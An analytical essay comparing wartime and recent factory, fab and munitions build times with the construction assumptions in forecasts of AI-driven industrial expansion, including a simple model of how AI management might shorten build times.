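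Even in Taiwan, a fab takes more than a year and a half to build. The Willow Run factory was partly in use after six months and made its first bomber after 18 months. A plausible reason why even the fastest fabs are no quicker is that their equipment is more specialized. Exyte describes a plant with 2,000 machines, each with about 50 connections for power, gases, water and other services, or 100,000 connections in all.

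After the first wafers, engineers also have to raise the yield, the share of chips that work, before the plant reaches full output. In Little and Graves's example, a wafer spent 45 days in the plant. At that speed, engineers who changed an early step would wait about six weeks to test a finished chip. They can push test wafers ahead of others, but every wafer still has to go through the whole sequence. Extra staff can do little to shorten this part of the ramp because the physical process takes that time.

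### Artillery shells

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States was making about 14,000 shells a month for its standard 155 mm howitzers. The Army aimed for 100,000 a month by October 2025. Output reached about 40,000 a month in 2024 and then stalled, according to *Army's 155mm production rate stalls* (Minadeo, 2025).

The main bottleneck is the shell's steel body. Breaking Defense's *Army well short of 155mm ammo production goal* (2026) gives figures for each plant from an audit by the Pentagon's inspector general.

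| Plant | Planned shell bodies a month | Output in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scranton, Pennsylvania | 35,000 | 15,000 |
| Mesquite, Texas | 30,000 | 0 |
| Wilkes-Barre, Pennsylvania | 21,000 | 21,000 |
| Ingersoll, Canada | 15,000 | 10,000 |
| Total | 101,000 | 46,000 |

The audit puts total output at 36,000, but this may exclude the Canadian plant, because it equals the output of the two Pennsylvania plants. A month earlier, an Army official had put total output at 56,000, according to Breaking Defense (2026). Depending on the figure used, output had grown between two and a half and four times in four years. By comparison, American munitions output as a whole grew about sevenfold in the three years after 1941.

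The Mesquite plant accounts for more than half of the shortfall in shell bodies. General Dynamics got the contract in November 2022 and opened the plant 18 months later, but the plant had made no usable shells by March 2026. The company chose machinery from Repkon, a Turkish firm, because a production line was already available, but that line had been designed for an older shell made from a different steel. Officials expected adapting the line to be faster than buying new equipment, according to the auditors' finding quoted in *New $500M Artillery Shell Plant Failed To Produce Any 155mm Parts* (Altman, 2026).

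ProPublica interviewed 36 current and former employees of General Dynamics and the government. They described robots that caught fire and presses that workers had to hit with sledgehammers. Congress had relaxed the contracting rules, and the Army ordered three production lines without first requiring proof that one line could make the newer shell. General Dynamics disputes this account. It is now replacing most of the Turkish machinery with conventional equipment and expects to start production in 2027, about five years after the first contract.

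Mesquite's failure resembles that of the Type XXI submarine, whose builders also began mass production without first testing a single example. Trying out one line would have taken months. Skipping that trial was an organizational decision, but the company now faces a physical delay while it waits for new machines.

Other parts of the shell have also faced delays. Scranton had trouble upgrading its equipment. Complete rounds also need propelling charges, which depended on imported nitrocellulose (Breaking Defense, 2025). The United States has not made its own TNT since the 1980s. The Army signed a contract for a TNT plant in November 2024, and Defence Blog's *U.S. Army commits $404M to build its first TNT plant* now puts completion at February 2029, more than four years later. By comparison, the wartime synthetic rubber industry reached full output in about two and a half years.

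The Army has also been slow to start building. In August 2025 it awarded a contract to design and build a new shell plant in Iowa (Chambers 2025, *Army invests $635M in cutting-edge artillery ammunition production facility*). Crews broke ground eleven months later, which is longer than the nine months it took to construct the average shell-loading plant in the Second World War. The comparison is inexact because the eleven months include design and the new plant will be more automated, but the plant will replace a line that dates from that war.

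### Ukraine's drones

Ukraine increased its output of small attack drones much faster than the United States increased its output of shells. Ukrainian manufacturers made very few of these drones in early 2022 and more than a million a year by 2024. A workshop can assemble a drone from motors, cameras and radios that factories, many of them in China, already mass-produce for civilian drones. The workshop can switch to a different radio without scrapping a press or a die, so frequent design changes cost little.

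The nearest American parallel to the drone is the Army truck, which the government could take straight from civilian production lines. Drones show how quickly output can rise when the items that take longest to obtain already exist, but they are weaker evidence about how fast anyone could build new factories for their motors and chips.

### Has the organizational share grown?

In the United States, organizational delays probably make up a larger share of build time than they did in 1942. Much of the added time comes before construction, in permits, waits for grid connections, and contracts. Somervell broke ground for the Pentagon eight weeks after ordering the plans, and by 1942 officials could ration steel and halt civilian production. Nobody in charge of building a data center or chip factory has that authority today. The gap would look smaller compared with early 1940, when officials had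 little power over industry and firms hesitated to expand.

Supply chains and specialized equipment account for much of the wait once a project has permission and money, and for the time that even Taiwan needs to build a fab. They cannot explain most of the gap between Taiwan and the United States, because both buy similar machines. The Wilkes-Barre plant, which makes shells, an old product, met its target.

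The gas turbine queue is harder to classify. American toolmakers had a nine-month backlog at the end of 1942, compared with about five years for gas turbine makers now. Buyers probably spend most of those five years waiting for other customers' orders to be filled, so doubling capacity could roughly halve the wait if orders did not grow. Low-risk contracts like those that got Alcoa to build aluminum plants might persuade turbine makers to expand, but buyers would still have to wait for the new capacity to open.

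## What do forecasts of AI-driven industrial expansion assume about build times?

The best-known forecasts of AI-driven growth have entire economies doubling in about a year, while buyers now wait years for a gas turbine. The forecasters assume a future in which machines can do nearly all human work, then ask how fast factories could make more factories. The answer depends partly on how long a factory takes to build, which most of them discuss in only a few sentences.

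### Forethought's two estimates

In Forethought's research note, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar describe an "industrial explosion" in three stages. AI systems would first direct human workers, watching them through phone cameras and giving each one advice. Robots would then replace the workers and build more robots. Eventually, nanotechnology would take over production, because very small machines are quicker to build.

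Davidson and Hadshar think the first stage could raise physical output about tenfold. In their estimate, individual workers become twice as productive, better planning makes firms three times as productive, and office workers moving into manual jobs double the workforce. Multiplying these factors gives twelve, which they round to ten. The calculation leaves out any extra machines the workers would need.

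For the robot stage, two methods of estimating how long the number of robots would take to double both give about a year. The most recent doubling took six years.

One method compares what factories produce in a year with what their buildings and equipment are worth. In 2022 US manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of physical capital (the note misprints both figures as billions). If all of that value went into new factories and machines, the capital stock would double in about two years. Labor costs absorb roughly half of the value, but Davidson and Hadshar expect round-the-clock operation to more than make up for this. They add that AI management might cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four, to a year or less.

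The other method estimates how soon a humanoid robot could pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works day and night under expert direction might do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year, and cost $100,000 to make. It would earn back its cost in five months.

Davidson and Hadshar then lengthen this estimate because the robots would need new factories. Robot makers today recover the cost of a factory over perhaps ten years. If the number of robots doubles every year, they have to recover it in one, so the factory's share of each robot's price rises tenfold. Building factories faster also costs more. Factories now take one to two years to build, and doubling the number of robots in five months would mean building new factories within weeks, which would be very expensive and might be impossible without better technology. Both added costs become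 small when doubling takes about two years, so Davidson and Hadshar settle on a doubling time of one to two years.

Davidson and Hadshar then halve this estimate, because AI would remove the human brainwork that may make up half of a robot's cost. This is the weakest step, because making the robot cheaper doesn't make its factory any faster to build. They put less weight on the payback method than on the factory comparison.

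The factory comparison treats slow construction as a small correction, on the grounds that ambitious factories can go up in under a year "when people are really trying". Its example is Tesla's car plant in Shanghai.

### Binder's input-output model

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder 2026) summarizes *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a series Damon Binder wrote while at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving. Binder uses input-output tables, the US government's record of what each industry buys from every other. War planners once funded such tables to learn how quickly industry could switch to making arms.

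The tables show, for example, how much steel and electricity it takes to make machinery, and how much machinery it takes to make steel. If industries reinvest everything they produce, one mix of industries can grow faster than any other, and the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate its growth rate. Binder finds that output would double about every year with American production methods of 2017 and robots in place of workers.

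Construction delays enter the model because capital under construction produces nothing. *The AI industrial explosion part 3* gives a simple version for an economy with one industry:

*g = a × e^(−gL)*

*g* is the yearly growth rate, *a* is how much new capital each unit of capital produces in a year, and *L* is the delay in years before new capital is usable. Capital that becomes usable today was produced *L* years ago, when the economy was smaller. The table applies the formula to two hypothetical economies.

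| Delay before new capital is usable | Doubling time if *a* = 0.8 | Doubling time if *a* = 1.6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 months | 5 months |
| 3 months | 12 months | 7 months |
| 1 year | 17 months | 11 months |
| 2 years | 22 months | 15 months |

Machines that are twice as productive halve the doubling time if they take no time to build, but shorten it by only about 30 percent if they take two years. Build times therefore matter more in forecasts of faster growth.

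The delay in this formula is shorter than the build time. As *AI industrial takeoff part 1* explains, builders add materials throughout a project, so if a factory takes six months to build, the average delay between adding material and finishing the factory is about three months. Binder assumes an average delay of six months for structures, which implies a build time of about a year, and one month for equipment. After an allowance for more costly mining, the economy doubles in 1.2 years if factories run at an emergency pace, or nine months if they never stop. People would also consume some of the output, which in one illustration lengthens the doubling time from 1.2 years to 2.2.

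Binder notes that Tesla built its Shanghai plant in 168 days, while most factories take one to two years. Robot crews working around the clock might need three to six months, but that is a guess, and the headline estimate allows about a year. The assumed one-month delay for equipment looks less secure, because some specialized machines take more than a year to arrive.

### Why the first doubling takes longer

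An economy can grow at that maximum rate only once it consists mostly of heavy industry, but the United States mainly produces services and consumer goods. If investors all ordered robot factories at once, they would compete for the output of a fairly small machinery industry. That industry would have to use many of its machines to make more machines before it could fill the orders, as toolmakers did in 1940.

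Binder modeled this transition with 71 industries. In the model, electricity generation doubles in about four years and then again in another two. It grows slowly because the industry is already large and needs a lot of equipment per unit of output. The number of robots grows from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years.

Construction delays account for much of those four years. With no delay and factories running at an emergency pace, the transition model gives 2.4 years for the first doubling of energy output. A six-month delay raises this to about four years, and a one-year delay to between five and six. If the average delay is half the build time, a one-year delay means that factories take two years to build.

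The third part of the series drops the assumption that production methods stay the same and finds doubling times of four to eight months. Much of the gain comes from returning to older methods. A 1947 steel mill, for example, used more workers and less machinery per ton than a modern one, which would be an advantage if robot labor were cheap.

In *The AI industrial explosion part 3*, Binder also sets a separate delay for each industry. The AI scenario assumes that regulatory and administrative time falls to zero and that physical work goes as fast as anyone has yet demonstrated. It still allows time for concrete to harden and for chip plants to raise their yields. It excludes order backlogs, so the delay for a large transformer is the three months it takes to make one, although buyers wait years.

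Leaving out the backlog is reasonable for an economy that is already growing steadily, because the model separately counts the plant needed to make transformers. It would be a mistake for the first few years, when that plant does not yet exist. The transition model therefore limits each industry to its installed capacity.

Binder expects much smaller gains from better management than Davidson and Hadshar do. In a typical manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile gets roughly 50 percent more output from the same inputs than the average plant. Binder assumes that AI could close about a third of that gap, for a gain of about 12 percent, compared with Davidson and Hadshar's factor of three. The figures are not strictly comparable, since Davidson and Hadshar's "top firms" may be further above average than a 90th-percentile plant. The two forecasts still reach similar doubling times,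 despite assuming very different gains from management.

### Forecasts that cite the war

*AI 2027*, a forecasting scenario, makes the most explicit wartime comparison. In one of its two endings, the United States and China create special economic zones in 2028, where AI plans production and officials waive the usual rules. By the end of that year, the zones produce a million robots a month. The zones' economy would double in about a year on its own, and trade with the human economy makes it grow faster.

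In an appendix, the forecasters compare AI-driven industrial expansion to the conversion of car factories during the Second World War, but expect it to be "about 5x faster" because superintelligent AI would manage it. They call the factor a reasonable guess and say they are very uncertain. At that speed, Willow Run would have taken about seven months instead of three years.

*AI 2027* gives no build time for the new factories that follow the converted ones. It instead notes that a car factory makes its own weight in cars in less than a year. Tesla's Shanghai plant produces about 1.5 million tons of cars annually and probably weighs well under a million tons. This is weak evidence about build times because it describes how much material passes through a finished plant, and many of the parts come from suppliers whose factories a robot economy would also have to copy.

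Scott Alexander, a co-author of the AI 2027 scenario, cites Willow Run in *My Takeaways From AI 2027*. He attributes its speed to nearly unlimited money and government support, talented managers, and Ford's existing ability to build and staff factories. He expects superintelligent AI to obtain all of these, partly by buying car companies. The scenario implies that if officials in the 1940s could do it in three years, superintelligence could do it in one. Alexander writes, "I have to admit I'm skeptical", though he says his only grounds for objecting are "vague heuristics".

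*Thoughts on AI 2027* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) cautions that, as far as its author knows, nobody involved expects events to move as fast as they do in the story. The forecasters chose the most plausible next step each time, which invites the planning fallacy, in which people underestimate how long a project will take because they leave out setbacks.

Todd bases his estimate of a billion robots a year on the total weight of the cars the world makes, which is about 90 million a year at roughly 1,500 kilograms each. If half of that weight went into 80-kilogram robots, it would make about 840 million. This calculation covers only the eventual output, so Todd relies on the example of wartime carmakers to estimate how long it would take to get there. In *Once robots can do physical jobs*, he says little of this will be new to people who follow the researcher Carl Shulman.

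A commenter on Todd's article guessed that wartime output of combat aircraft rose tenfold in one to two years and then doubled each year. Airframe output by weight roughly fits this guess until 1944, when growth slowed to 45 percent.

### An estimate with human managers

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for Epoch AI, gives the most detailed account of factory build times. It assumes that robots suddenly become very useful but that ordinary people still run the factories.

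These forecasts are based on how much faster production grew after past shocks. The war raised the annual growth factor for American fighter output from 1.25 to 2.8, a 2.2-fold increase. For Soviet tanks, the increase was about 1.4-fold. Output of four-legged robots now grows about 2.3-fold a year. If that growth factor also rose 1.4- to 2.2-fold, output would double roughly every five to eight months.

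Denain and Rivière then check what might hold production back. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months, and they use six to nine months as the build time in China when money is not a constraint. Elsewhere, a comparable plant usually takes two years or more to build. Refitting an existing car plant takes six to ten months.

The scarcest parts are reducers, precision gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. Even if every reducer made today went into humanoid robots, they would supply only about 500,000 robots a year. If demand jumped at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think output of 5 to 10 million humanoids a year would be plausible by the end of 2030. In *AI 2027*, robot production reaches 12 million a year within months of the zones being set up.

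### The assumptions compared

| Forecast | Starting point | Doubling time | Assumed factory build time | Source of the build time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | Robots can do all physical work | About 1 year | 1–2 years, or under 1 year with great effort | Current practice and Tesla Shanghai |
| *AI industrial takeoff part 1* | Automated economy, already mostly heavy industry | About 1 year | About 1 year | Judgment, with Tesla Shanghai as best case |
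| Binder, transition | Today's US economy, fully automated | 4 years for electricity, then 2 | Around 1 year | Same |
| *The AI industrial explosion part 3* | Automated economy with new mix of methods | 4–8 months | Fastest demonstrated, without permits or queues | Industry data |
| *AI 2027* | Superintelligence in 2028 | About 1 year, or less with trade | None for new plants; conversion 5 times faster than in the war | Guess |
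| Todd | Useful robots and existing car plants | Not given | Conversion in a few years | Second World War |
| Denain and Rivière | Jump in demand, human managers | 5–8 months for four-legged robots, 10–16 for mature types | 6–9 months in China, 2 years or more elsewhere | Tesla Shanghai and other recent plants |

Several of these forecasts rely on the same example, a car plant in Shanghai. The plant took six to eight months, depending on whether one measures to the end of construction or to the first trial cars. Neither figure includes the time to reach full output. A car plant is a reasonable model for a robot assembly plant, but a poor one for a power station or a chip factory.

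### Critics on both sides

Some readers think these estimates are too slow. One engineer, commenting on *The AI industrial explosion part 3*, argues that most industrial processes run faster when everything is smaller, and that machinery a fifth of normal size could double in quantity in about five weeks. Others told Forethought that superintelligent AI might skip large robots and go straight to nanotechnology. Neither proposal relies on building ordinary factories, so evidence about those factories can't show whether the proposals are right.

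A commenter on *AI industrial takeoff part 1* suggests that chip production could be the main bottleneck, because chipmaking is complex and new capacity takes so long to build. Binder replies that chips are a small share of the capital required, and that building more capacity can make up for longer lead times. Building more works once growth is under way, because an economy can start enough chip plants each year to meet demand two years later, but it doesn't help before the first of those plants opens.

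A more general objection is that even technology that works spreads slowly. Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* gives the example of Waymo, whose self-driving cars work but will take years to replace most taxis because factories and regulatory approval take time. Forecasters who assume that officials waive the rules leave out the regulatory part of this delay.

The economists Jones and Tonetti find that the tasks that improve most slowly, the "weak links", hold back total output even when machines get rapidly better at everything else. Binder responds to a similar objection by calculating that if people still had to do one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before labor ran short. This assumes that the freed workers can learn the remaining task quickly, but training them to install chipmaking equipment,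 for example, could take a long time.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* expects AI to speed up growth, but by orders of magnitude less than these forecasters do. It criticizes models, including an earlier one of Davidson's, that assume output can rise in proportion to capital. Binder's tables separate different kinds of capital but still assume that twice as many factories make twice as much.

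Other disagreements are about when automation will arrive. In Epoch AI's 2023 review *Explosive Growth from AI*, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu find that arguments about physical bottlenecks often fail under scrutiny. Yet they give only about even odds that widespread automation, followed by explosive growth, will happen by the end of the century. Someone could accept every build time in the table and still agree with those odds.

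## Would AI direction shorten build times as wartime organization did?

*AI 2027* guesses that AI could convert factories about five times faster than wartime officials did. Whether that is plausible depends on what made the wartime conversions fast. Some of the speed came from officials' decisions, which AI might make sooner and better. The rest came from legal powers, cranes, machine tools and people who worked nights, which planning alone can't supply.

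| What saved time in the war | What AI could supply | What must come from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Standard designs | The design, and a check of every drawing | Buyers who accept the same model |
| Parallel work | The schedule and the division into parts | Space, cranes and crews for each part |
| Fast decisions | Most choices inside a company | Permits, land and public money, from government |
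| Priority allocation | The calculation of who gets what | Legal force, from government |
| Rapid training | Step-by-step guidance, and skills that robots can copy | The robots |
| Multiple shifts | The staffing plan | People or robots for the night shift |
| New equipment | The design | Machine builders with spare capacity |
| Accepted defects | Earlier warning of some faults | Someone with authority to accept the risk |

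AI's clearest advantage is in drawings and plans. Software that compared each part with the whole aircraft could have caught many of the errors in Ford's B-24 drawings before toolmakers cut any metal. It could not have prevented the changes that crews requested after flying in combat.

Priority allocation needs authority as well as calculation. AI could probably have made the decisions that overwhelmed the War Production Board's staff under the Production Requirements Plan. But mills honored the Board's later allotments because they carried the government's authority. An AI planner working for one company can only order earlier or pay more, which pushes other buyers down the queue.

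### What AI can already do in design and factory work

Evidence on AI in engineering design still consists mostly of demonstrations. *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes a car transmission that GPT-6 Astra modeled in FreeCAD, a program for engineering drawings. Before making a transmission, a manufacturer must also decide how exact each part has to be, design the tools and test the result. The demonstration is therefore weak evidence about how much sooner a factory could start production.

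Forethought argues that AI would improve scheduling, factory planning and the guidance of workers, but offers no measurements. In its account, AI would follow everyone on a complicated project in real time, adjust the plan as things changed, and use the data to find better methods for whole factories. Admiral Vickery spread good methods between shipyards in a similar way, but he could visit only one at a time.

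Forethought bases its estimate of the gain on how far the best workers and firms outperform the average. The best workers in a firm, for example, produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average worker. These gaps may not show how much advice can achieve, because a top firm may own better machines or sell a more valuable product, and a fast worker may be stronger or more practiced. Forethought accepts that the pace of adoption would depend on regulation and how readily people adapt.

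Measurements of robot control are much better. In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced a trial on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. According to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a humanoid robot took metal brackets from bins of loose parts and placed them in containers in the order the line needed them. One AI model kept track of the job while another controlled the arms and hands. The robot succeeded 96 percent of the time.

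DeepMind did not disclose how long the trial lasted, how many attempts the robot made or how fast the line was running. If the success rate applies to each bracket, the robot would fill a container of 20 without a mistake less than half the time, but it is far more reliable if the rate applies to each full container.

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested general-purpose models on a simulated humanoid with 29 joints. Each model had five practice runs at each of ten tasks and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It was then tested in ten new scenes per task, with different rooms, lighting and layouts. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, including all ten at fitting a part onto a cart delivered by a conveyor, which is close to assembly work. No model reliably loaded a dishwasher, and none got any laundry into a washing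 machine.

Results on physical robots are lower but rising fast. The robotics company XDOF ran 16 tasks 30 times each on two-armed robots. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 41.2 percent of attempts, up from 19.6 percent for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. The newer model unfolded a T-shirt, which other models had failed to do in 143 attempts.

Speed and cost are further behind. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that on one benchmark with physical robots, the top language model fully completes one in ten of the hardest tasks. Each completed task takes about 30 minutes and costs $115 in computing, which would buy four to nine hours of labor at the $13 to $26 an hour that Forethought gives for American laborers. Playground projects that if the pace since September 2026 continues for a year, the top system would complete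 nine in ten of these tasks, in about 3 minutes and for $12 each, though three months is a short period from which to project a year. At the slower pace of the past two years, it would complete about a quarter of them.

*Robot-Use Agents* attributes part of the slowness to long delays between a language model's commands. These delays matter less for bolting down a machine than for keeping up with a moving assembly line. In Anthropic's tests, before the autumn results, models mostly failed when they controlled a robot's joints directly but could do useful work by supervising a separate controller. DeepMind divided the work in a similar way at Mercedes-Benz.

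All of these tests measured performance on tasks. Measuring a cut in build time would require comparing how long similar plants took, with and without AI direction, from the decision to build until the first output. A robot that sorts brackets can replace a worker on an existing line without changing how long the line took to build.

### A model with two terms

A simple equation connects faster management to build time:

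*new build time = organizational time ÷ speedup + physical time*

Suppose a plant takes 30 months to build, with 18 months of organizational work and 12 months of physical work. If AI does the organizational work ten times faster, that work takes 1.8 months and the whole build takes 13.8 months.

| Speedup of organizational work | Build time in months | How many times faster overall |
|---|---|---|
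| None | 30 | 1 |
| 2-fold | 21 | 1.4 |
| 10-fold | 13.8 | 2.2 |
| 100-fold | 12.2 | 2.5 |

The first tenfold speedup saves 16.2 months, and the next saves only 1.6. No speedup gets the build time below 12 months.

The split between 18 and 12 months is made up, but chip plants give some idea of what real splits look like. If American fabs had matched Taiwan's average construction time in the 2010s, they would have gone up 1.4 times as fast. The Exyte executive's figures, which include design and permits, imply a factor of 1.9. Taiwanese builders presumably waste some time too, so AI might speed up building by more than this.

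A fivefold speedup is much harder to reach, because even if AI eliminated all organizational time, that time would have to make up at least 80 percent of the original build time. The same limit applies to ramp time. At Willow Run, a fivefold speedup would have required all the physical work, including making the dies and machine tools, to fit into about seven of the 36 months. Even Boeing's existing plant took twice that long to deliver its first mass-produced B-17, though not all of that time was spent on physical work.

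AI also controls only part of the organizational time. Suppose 8 of the 18 months go to design, contracts and scheduling, and the other 10 to permits and local consent. If AI makes the first part ten times faster and officials change nothing, the plant takes 0.8 + 10 + 12 = 22.8 months. To get to 13.8, government must also cut its 10 months to one. AI could help officials read applications faster, but the law sets the length of required public comment periods.

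The equation holds only if all the time in it lies on the critical path. Suppose the plant also needs a transformer that arrives 16 months after the order. In a 30-month schedule, the company can order it late without causing a delay. In a 13.8-month schedule, the transformer holds up the opening even if the company orders it on the first day. Speeding up one part of a project therefore often saves less time than the equation predicts.

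If all companies plan faster, they lose some of the time they save, because they all join the queue for gas turbines earlier and the turbine makers still deliver the same number each year.

### How the physical term could fall

The 12-month minimum holds only for a particular design and set of processes. Wartime builders often lowered the physical minimum by changing what they built, as with the Liberty ship's old-fashioned engine and the Pentagon's ramps. AI could consider far more such substitutions than a human team and check how each would affect the rest of the design.

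Suppose the 12 physical months consist of six to make one large machine, four to install it and two for trial runs. The designers replace the large machine with four smaller ones, which separate workshops can make at the same time in three months. The workshops deliver them already wired and tested, so installation takes three months. With two months of trial runs, the physical work now takes eight months, and with the tenfold organizational speedup the plant takes 9.8 months instead of 13.8.

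Smaller parts can also shorten the process itself. A metal casting half as large in every direction cools in roughly a quarter of the time, because heat has a shorter distance to travel. Forethought also notes that small objects have more surface area relative to their volume, which lets them absorb material faster. But replacing one large machine with four small ones may take more metal and energy, and it works only if four workshops have room for the orders. Abilene's developer avoided the long wait for turbines by ordering small ones, but these would be harder to get if every developer ordered them.

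Processes improve partly through experience. Forethought's collected estimates of how many times production must double before costs halve range from 1 to 2.5 for hardware industries and from 1 to 10 for chemicals, with 3 for the whole economy. Wright's rule, with a 20 percent saving per doubling, also gives about three doublings. If robots and factories doubled every year, costs would then halve in about three years. Lower costs do not guarantee shorter build times, because a furnace can become cheaper and still take as long to heat.

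New processes also need testing. At the Mesquite shell plant, AI might have predicted that a line designed for one steel would work poorly with another. If not, someone would still have had to run the line and measure the results, and that trial would have been part of the physical portion of the build time.

### Reasons to expect at least wartime speed

Wartime planning was slow and often confused. Programs changed constantly, and the scheme for rationing metals came late. Industry still expanded quickly, so an organization that made fewer mistakes could presumably have expanded it faster.

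The wartime shortage of experienced people is an even better reason to expect AI direction to shorten build times. Aircraft companies could not train managers as fast as they hired workers. A company can run more copies of an AI manager as soon as it has the computers, and every copy starts with the same knowledge.

Robots could gain from copying too. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* describes the usual way to teach a robot a task, in which a person operates it remotely hundreds of times and engineers train a model on the recordings. Training the first robot this way is slow, but others of the same type can then use the model. In the Artificial Analysis test, each new attempt began with a copy of the notes and code from practice. Wartime plants could not copy skills this way, and several other producers of the B-24 had to relearn much of what Consolidated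 already knew. Some of that loss came from tooling and drawings, so copying skills would not have removed all of it.

Robots could also work at night. Filling the empty shifts at the median aircraft plant in late 1942 could have nearly doubled output from the same buildings and machines, if materials and parts had kept up.

In the aircraft plants that Ilzetzki studied, managers looked for better methods mainly when they were short of capacity. An AI manager could look all the time, because searching would take it little effort. Each improvement would still bring only a one-time gain.

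### Reasons to expect less

The United States drew heavily on existing industry, especially its carmakers. An AI-led expansion could begin the same way, but within a few years it would run out of plants to convert and need new ones.

Wartime products were also simpler. Beginners could learn much of the work on a Liberty ship in months, whereas chip plants need highly specialized machines and robots need precision gears. Experience with ships and bombers is therefore a poor guide to how fast the suppliers of those machines and gears can grow.

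Government power is harder to replace with intelligence. AI could advise a government that again wanted to ration metals or clear people from their homes, but it could not make voters or courts accept these measures. This limit matters less in a country whose government already has such powers, or during a war.

The greatest difference is that an industry that expands itself must make the machines that make its machines. American toolmaking came closest to this during the war. Its output doubled about once a year between 1939 and 1941, roughly the pace several forecasters expect of a robot economy. But its workforce grew 2.6-fold in those two years, and it took steel, power and buildings from an economy many times its size. A robot economy would also have to build the extra workers, and eventually the steel mills and power stations. Total American manufacturing capital grew much more slowly,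 at a pace that would have doubled it in a little over six years.

Defenders of the forecasts can reply that the government was trying to produce weapons, which don't add to industrial capacity, rather than to make industry grow as fast as possible. If toolmakers had kept more of their lathes to make other lathes, capital would have grown faster. The wartime record therefore doesn't set an upper limit on how quickly industry can expand itself. It also doesn't show whether mines, mills and power stations could all grow together at the toolmakers' pace.

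The case that AI direction would shorten build times as wartime organization did is strongest where buildings and machines already exist and people are the constraint. It is weaker for new plants, and weakest for an economy that has to double its heavy industry. Cutting the build time of a new plant by about half seems plausible if officials cooperate, because organizational delays are large in the United States today. Much bigger cuts depend on how far the physical work can be sped up.

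### Which historical case fits each stage?

Forethought's robot stage covers several kinds of building, and each has a different historical parallel.

| Stage | Closest case | What happened | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI directs people in existing plants | Busy aircraft plants, 1943 | Productivity rose within a year | Today's plants may have less to learn |
| Car plants switch to robots | Ford and the B-24 | 18 months to the first bomber, 36 to full output | Ford's building was new, and a bomber is far larger than a robot |
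| Companies build new plants with known methods | Synthetic rubber | Two and a half years from Pearl Harbor to full output | Chip plants are more complex |
| Industry mostly makes more industry | Soviet engineering, 1928–1940 | Buildings and equipment doubled about every four years | Human workers and planners |
| Nanotechnology | B Reactor | Nearly 16 months from construction to startup | Physicists had already shown that the reaction worked |

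The first stage has barely begun in robotics, where BMW Group still describes its factory robots as pilot projects. This stage needs the least new equipment, so it could move fastest once managers trust AI advice.

The second stage would probably take less than Ford's three years. Denain and Rivière estimate that refitting an existing car plant would take six to ten months. If suppliers already made motors, gears and sensors in large numbers, robot output could rise as quickly as Ukraine's drone output did. If not, a lack of gears would delay the converted plants, as a lack of pumps delayed the Big Inch.

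The Soviet case is the best match for a state that puts much of its output into making more machinery. It also gives the least support to forecasts of yearly doubling, though automated factories could work longer hours and wouldn't need to train former farmers. Even the B Reactor is a poor match for nanotechnology, because DuPont started construction six months after the first chain reaction and its engineers could scale up a process that physicists had measured. Forethought points to bacteria as evidence that tiny things can copy themselves within hours, but bacteria don't build reactors or robots, and engineers would first have to find out how to make something that small build them.
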